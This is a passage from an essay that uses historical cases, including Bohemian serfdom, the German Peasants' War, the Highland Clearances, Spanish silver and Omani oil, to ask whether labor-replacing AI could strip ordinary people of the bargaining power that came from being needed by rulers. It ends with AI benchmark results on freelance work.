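This is the best quantitative evidence for Domar, but it measures only the net result of the two channels. It also can't show that scarcity created serfdom, because the crown in that country already enforced serfdom and forbade lords to compete for serfs. Lords often set labor dues according to the size of a farm, and larger farms kept more oxen and horses, so some of the extra labor may simply have been a charge on land. Klein and Ogilvie have a good answer to the worry that forced labor determined how much land each household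 had, since village charters had fixed farm sizes long before and serfs needed permission to leave.

The effect also faded as land per household rose, and it disappeared above about 30 hectares. Klein and Ogilvie think that lords in such thinly populated villages had reached a physical limit, because serfs needed most of their labor to stay alive. After the Thirty Years War ended in 1648, lords in badly depopulated villages suspended forced labor for a time.

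### The German Peasants' War

Strong villages didn't always protect peasants, even in the west. In the summer of 1524 the serfs of Stühlingen, in southwestern Germany, rebelled after a countess made them gather snail shells for use as thread bobbins. They drew up 62 complaints, according to the London Review of Books. The revolt then spread across much of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German and neighboring territories, and well over 100,000 people joined.

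The rebels were well organized. The World History Encyclopedia describes bands of 2,000 to 8,000 or more, each with a governing body that agreed on laws and kept order. In March 1525, the Twelve Articles gave them a common program. The historian Lyndal Roper writes in *How the German Peasants’ War Exposed 16th-Century Europe’s Fragile Foundations* (2025) that Sebastian Lotzer, a furrier, probably compiled them from hundreds of local complaints. Printers spread them throughout Germany. The articles demanded that villages elect their own pastors and, as Religion News Service summarizes them, that people be free of dues with no basis in the Bible. The rebels also wanted an end to serfdom and to the lords' control of woods and water.

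The peasants were winning for several months, and Roper writes that for most of the war they humiliated lords without killing them. In May the lords' armies began to win. In just over two months these armies killed between 70,000 and 100,000 people, perhaps 1 percent of the population in the war zone. The World History Encyclopedia's *German Peasants' War* attributes the defeat to poor weapons, inexperienced leaders and the lack of a united front. Martin Luther, whose writings on Christian freedom had inspired many of the rebels, sided with the princes.

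The lords killed these people even though they depended on them for income. Losing one peasant in a hundred would cost a lord some rent, but he might have lost all of it if the peasants had won the war. By 1525 the population was growing again in much of Germany, so survivors could probably take over most of the empty farms. Lords had a reason to preserve a peasantry, but their need for one did little to protect a peasant who threatened their rule.

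Peasant resistance may have continued in a different form after the defeat. The German historian Winfried Schulze argued in the 1970s that after 1525 rulers increasingly steered such conflicts into petitions and lawsuits, and that peasants learned to use them, sometimes suing their lords in the empire's highest courts. If he is right, the rebels won something for later generations, because the revolt gave rulers a motive to provide a safer outlet for grievances. Peasants could use a lawsuit to challenge a particular due or service, but not to win the new order the rebels had fought for.

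### Leverage without coordination

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2026), Borretti argues that being needed did so little for peasants because they couldn't coordinate. On his account, a group has power if it can threaten the state with violence or by withholding work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants had enormous material leverage because they grew all the food, but they were too poor, illiterate and scattered to use it.

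This view fits Russian serfs, whom Borretti mentions, and fits Brenner's eastern villages fairly well. It is too sweeping for the west, where, in Brenner's account, peasants elected magistrates and bargained over rents. The historian Peter Blickle gave such communities an even larger role. In his account, villages in southern Germany and Switzerland governed themselves through assemblies, officers and courts, and many rebels in 1525 wanted to build a whole political order on that basis. Most of these people couldn't read, but they met at the church and in the fields, and they could find someone else, such as a furrier, to write for them.

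Peasants coordinated best within the village, though, where they could wear down a single lord over generations. In 1525 they coordinated across whole regions and still lost, because the lords coordinated too and had better armies. Domar's guess about England also depends on coordination among lords, since he thought landowners there were too divided to restore serfdom. Borretti's formula would fit the history better if it compared how well each side could act together, instead of including only whether the people at the bottom could.

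### What is left of the AI argument

Historically, rulers who needed peasants did not always have to treat them well. That need helped peasants who could leave or organize, but it gave lords a motive to bind those who couldn't.

Being needed may still have protected industrial workers. Borretti thinks that, unlike peasants, they could read, had some money and lived close together in cities. A strike in a few factories or ports could hurt an entire economy, and states came to rely on mass taxation and mass armies. Duvenaud likewise limits his claim to the last two or three centuries. If they are right, AI threatens a protection that is fairly recent, and its recency should make people less confident that it will last.

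It would also not be enough for people to keep their jobs. Borretti imagines a future in which AI does the vital work and people are employed as personal chefs, fitness instructors and podcasters. They might be well paid, but they would not threaten anyone by going on strike.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests a different danger for the period before AI can do everything. If AI lowered wages in most jobs while a few kinds of human work remained valuable, employers would badly need the people who do that work, and those people would have worse alternatives. In the model, both changes increase coercion. Modern labor law and competition between employers protect against this, but coercion might increase if those protections failed.

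Defenders of the original argument can reasonably reply that even a coerced peasant had to be kept alive. Bohemian lords stopped adding labor dues when their serfs had no more labor to spare, and Domar's landowners left their serfs enough to live on. This minimum held even under rulers who recognized almost no other limit, and labor-replacing AI could remove it.

AI could also remove the motive for coercion, since a lord who doesn't need tenants has no reason to chase runaways. Serfs in Domar's crowded countries became free in roughly this way. They remained poor, but they could still rent a plot or work for enough to live on, because somebody still had a use for their labor.

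## What happened when rulers found substitutes for people

Landowners in the Scottish Highlands needed their tenants first as fighters and then as laborers on the shore, and eventually hardly needed them at all. The change took about a century, and families often lived through more than one stage.

### The Highland Clearances

Until the middle of the eighteenth century, a Scottish Highland clan chief counted his wealth partly in men. He often accepted less rent than his land could have earned, because each family on it could supply a fighter. In 1746 the government defeated a Highland-led rising at Culloden, and Parliament then disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' private courts. A chief who could no longer raise an army of his own had less reason to keep rents low. But some chiefs had started charging commercial rents before Culloden, and others went on recruiting tenants for the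 British army afterwards, promising land to families that gave a son.

Sheep farmers from the south could pay far more rent than the existing tenants, and in the 1760s landlords began to clear the inland valleys for them. In 1792 people in Ross-shire rounded up thousands of sheep and started driving them out of the county, but soldiers stopped them.

On the west coast and in the islands, though, landlords still wanted people to make kelp, the ash of burned seaweed, which soap and glass makers used as a source of alkali. War with France interrupted supplies of a Spanish alternative, and the price of kelp rose to around £20 a ton. The work required many workers, and the landlords kept most of the money. They settled families on crofts, plots too small to live on, so that the tenants had to make kelp to pay the rent.

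Many Highlanders preferred to leave for North America, so landlords backed the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited how many people a ship could carry and required better food and medical care. Conditions on emigrant ships were often terrible, and some supporters surely meant well, but the act also raised fares beyond what most tenants could afford. The lord in the worked example also kept his tenant by making it more expensive to leave.

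The Spanish product returned after peace came in 1815, the government later cut the duties on it, and by about 1830 kelp sold for a small fraction of its wartime price. Landlords who had tried to stop people from emigrating now wanted them to leave. Parliament repealed the 1803 act in 1827, and some landlords asked the government to pay for emigration. More evictions came after the potato crop failed in 1846. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, who had bought islands from old landowning families in debt, shipped well over a thousand people to Canada, some of them by force. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, by contrast, ruined himself feeding his tenants during the famine.

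The Clearances are good evidence that people can lose badly when a landlord finds something more profitable than their rent. They are much weaker evidence that people had benefited from being needed, since landlords tried hardest to stop kelp workers from leaving when they needed them most.

### Enclosure in England

Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned England's open fields and common land into separate private farms. People with legal rights in the land received a share or some compensation, but laborers who had regularly grazed a cow there without a legal right often got nothing.

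On LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI, one commenter cited enclosure as a reason for pessimism. He argued that the elite impoverished most of the country while the economy did fine, and that most of the people who lost their living from the land stayed poor until they died. Another commenter replied that England went on to lead the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised living standards for every class, and that any policy looks bad if one counts only the losers. The first commenter answered that his claim was that "we won't be fine", not that nobody would be fine later on, and that with AI the winners might be a trillion machines and a handful of people.

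"Most of the country" is probably too strong, because historians disagree about how much the poor lost, and enclosed farms still employed laborers. The optimist is right that wages eventually rose, but they rose because factories, railways and towns needed workers, and labor-replacing AI would by definition remove that need. Enclosure is a reassuring precedent only if AI leaves plenty of work that people do better than AI.

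### Soldiers, silver and officials

From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers raised armies without relying on their own subjects. They bought boys from outside the Muslim world, often Turks from the steppe, and trained them as slave soldiers, or mamluks. European kings, by contrast, had to get cavalry from landholding nobles, who could ask for something in return.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, looked for the effects of this difference by comparing how long monarchs ruled. In the eighth century, reigns in Western Europe and the Islamic world were about equally long. After that, Christian kings' reigns grew steadily longer relative to those of sultans. Blaydes and Chaney argue that nobles who supplied a king's army could also limit his power, and that these limits made his rule more stable. Sultans with mamluks had less need to bargain with local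 notables, so similar limits did not develop.

The length of a king's reign is a very indirect measure of how his subjects fared, and the two regions differed in many other ways, including how thrones passed from father to son. Also, the people who lost bargaining power were notables, not peasants.

The caliphs and sultans, too, still depended on their soldiers. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years soldiers installed and removed several of his successors. In 1250 Egypt's mamluks killed their sultan and took power, which they held until 1517. A ruler who replaced his army with AI would likewise depend on the AI and on anyone else who could control it.

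Silver from the Americas gave the kings of Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, a new source of money. For new taxes, they needed the consent of the Cortes, a parliament that represented eighteen cities by the sixteenth century. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, examine the Crown's silver income alongside its borrowing and its dealings with the Cortes. At its peak in 1587–89, silver supplied 29 percent of royal revenue, a larger share than Norway got from oil and gas in the early 2000s.

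That was never enough to pay for Philip II's wars. But it persuaded bankers in Genoa that he could repay them, so he could borrow first, fight, and go to the Cortes when the money ran out. By 1598 his long-term debt was seven times his annual revenue, whereas Henry VIII of England had never managed to borrow more than twice his own.

In 1575 Philip stopped paying his bankers and asked the Cortes to triple the sales tax. While the Cortes held out, his unpaid soldiers in the Netherlands sacked Antwerp, a city loyal to him. The Cortes then agreed to double the tax but got few concessions and no new control over spending. It did better after the Armada's defeat in 1588, when it attached conditions to a new tax, at least on paper.

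This is a case study, and it can't show what the Cortes would have become without silver. Drelichman and Voth think, plausibly, that the bankers would not have lent so much merely on the chance that the Cortes might pay later. But the Crown had been getting stronger for decades. It had already given key posts to career officials instead of nobles, and it had put down a revolt of the cities in 1521, more than twenty years before the great silver mines opened. Still, if Drelichman and Voth are right, a substitute for less than a third of the king's revenue was enough for him to bypass his parliament.

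The silver enriched Spain only temporarily. Charotti and co-authors estimated how Spain would have developed without it. Spain's actual income per person was close to 40 percent above this estimate in 1600, but 40 percent below it by 1750.

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage argues more broadly that career officials reduced rulers' need to consult their subjects. Early rulers often didn't know how much their subjects produced, so they had to ask, usually through a council or assembly, and the subjects could bargain over the answer. Rulers with officials who could survey land and record harvests didn't have to ask. Stasavage compared societies around the world, using anthropological records and the histories of China, the Islamic world and Europe. He found that rulers with a central bureaucracy were less likely to govern with councils. By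 his estimates, China's Song dynasty collected about a tenth of the country's output in taxes, while English and French kings around 1300 collected closer to a hundredth.

The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the bureaucracy or the weak council came first, since a ruler could crush his council and then hire officials. Stasavage thinks the order matters a great deal, because a strong assembly can keep control of a bureaucracy that develops later, as England's did, but an assembly has a hard time getting started under a ruler who already has a bureaucracy.

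### Oil and the fear of revolt

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Child mortality normally covers the first five years of life and infant mortality only the first, so the real gap is probably wider. Neither government relied mainly on taxing its people, so Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, asked why Oman's government looked after its population.

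They answer that Oman's rulers feared a revolution. Oil income alone had changed little. In 1968 the old sultan, Said, put 75 percent of his budget into defense, 1.3 percent into health and 0.8 percent into education. He thought schools bred rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

By then, Marxist rebels in the south wanted to take over the whole country, and in 1970 another group began attacks farther north. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing and within days began spending on schools and clinics. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept building up the army, and he used oil revenue to pay for all of this.

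Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on countries around the world. For each country where an organized mass movement threatened the regime, they used countries without such a threat to estimate what would otherwise have happened. In oil-rich states where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than estimated. Separatist movements brought no consistent improvement, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to buy people off. The school result comes from only nine countries with such threats, and the benefits appeared only where the movements were left-wing. Revolts also don't happen at random, so other differences between the countries may explain some of the result.

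Even so, this is the best evidence that people can win something from a ruler who doesn't need their taxes. They have to frighten him, and he has to be able to afford concessions.

Drago and Laine cite this research but doubt that people could frighten a state that has AI surveillance and armed drones. They use the sociologist Michael Mann's idea of infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout the country. Pre-industrial kings had little of it, and Drago and Laine expect a state with advanced AI to have far more than any state today.

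Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that concessions last, because cutting a welfare program gives a ruler's opponents something to unite around. But that argument holds only while the ruler still worries about united opponents, so the dispute depends on how AI affects the threat of revolt.

Norway fared better. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. This fits Stasavage's point about the order of events.

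Norway has never really stopped needing its people, however. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue, and much of the rest comes from Norwegians who work and spend. Norway's experience shows that a good democracy can handle a large windfall, but no democracy has yet had to govern citizens whose work was worth almost nothing.

### Would elites still need people, or the law protect them?

A common reply to the pessimists is that companies need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which this is true of only some owners. People buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. AI replaces all the skilled workers and wipes out the middle class, so everyone earns the same unskilled wage.

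Suppose that wage is 10. Each good costs 1 to buy and 0.5 to make, so every worker buys the first ten goods. The owner who makes the fifth good already sells to everybody and wants no taxes, while the owner who makes the twelfth sells to nobody. If the government took a third of all profits and shared the money equally, each worker would have 12 to spend and could buy the twelfth good too. Its maker would be willing to pay the tax because he would keep two-thirds of his new profit, and without the tax he would have no profit at all.

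If the maker of the twelfth good controls the government, workers get a basic income. If the owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities can outbid the rest and keep the tax at zero. So even in a model designed to account for the need for customers, that need helps workers only under some political arrangements.

The model also leaves everyone an unskilled wage. If that wage fell to zero, workers would buy nothing, owners would make no profit from selling to them, and a tax on those profits would raise nothing to hand out. Drago and Laine argue that the economy could then run largely without ordinary consumers. Powerful companies, states and individuals would trade land, energy and computing power among themselves and pursue projects such as colonizing Mars. Medieval lords were in a fairly similar position, since they lived well without selling much to peasants.

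A better hope is that votes and laws outlast the need that helped produce them. This happened in the Highlands, though too late for most of the people landlords had evicted. In the early 1880s crofters on Skye and elsewhere withheld rent, occupied grazing land and fought the police. Parliament gave many of them the vote in 1884, their candidates won several Highland seats in 1885, and an act of 1886 gave crofters secure tenure and a way to get fair rents. Their landlords needed them no more than before, but the Parliament that helped them answered to millions of other working people whose labor Britain still depended on.

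Universal suffrage is only about a century old in most democracies, and governments have needed workers and taxpayers throughout. Castile's Cortes kept its legal right to approve taxes, but Philip found a way to make them very hard to refuse. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that incentives will override institutions in the long run. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) describes how AI has already concentrated capital in a few technology companies, which gives them more reason to try to control their regulators. The paper argues that this may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt protective policies.

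Elites also need one another. A billionaire wants courts that protect him from other billionaires, and a ruler wants allies who won't overthrow him. These needs would probably preserve some law, but it is less clear that the law would cover anyone else. The nobles who restrained medieval kings mostly protected themselves, as did the Prussian landowners who made Frederick II back down over serfdom. Rival elites sometimes look for popular support, but usually because ordinary people have votes, money or numbers that could help them win.

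Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two accounts of slow decline, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back, and that they may do so well before superhuman AI arrives. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of such AI a "social singularity".

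This criticism seems right. People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they can still strike and vote. But the people of Ross-shire saw the sheep coming in 1792, organized, and lost to the army within days. Jedlička shows that more outcomes are possible than the gradual accounts allow, but doesn't show that the better ones are likely.

### How far AI has replaced workers

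Earlier substitutes did only part of what people did. Sheep gave landlords an income but not soldiers, and rulers with Mamluk armies still needed peasants to grow food. Silver let Philip II hire soldiers, but he still depended on them, and they sacked Antwerp when he failed to pay them. People whom one employer no longer wanted could also work for another. Evicted Highlanders went to Glasgow's factories, Canadian farms and the British army, and many eventually did better there. Labor-replacing AI would take over nearly all these functions at once, and the other employers could use it too.

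Today's AI is well short of that, but it is improving quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much online freelance work AI can do. It gives AI systems real projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as the professionals' work. The best system at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, scored 41.3 percent, against about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

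The index covers self-contained projects that a freelancer can finish on a computer and leaves out work that depends on teamwork or repeated contact with a client, so a score on it is not the share of jobs that AI can do. A company that can automate a project may also keep the worker and give her something else to do. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* compared forecasts of which occupations are most exposed and found that they differ widely. The index also leaves out all physical work, so it is poor evidence about farming, policing and soldiering, the work that rulers have needed from ordinary people the longest.
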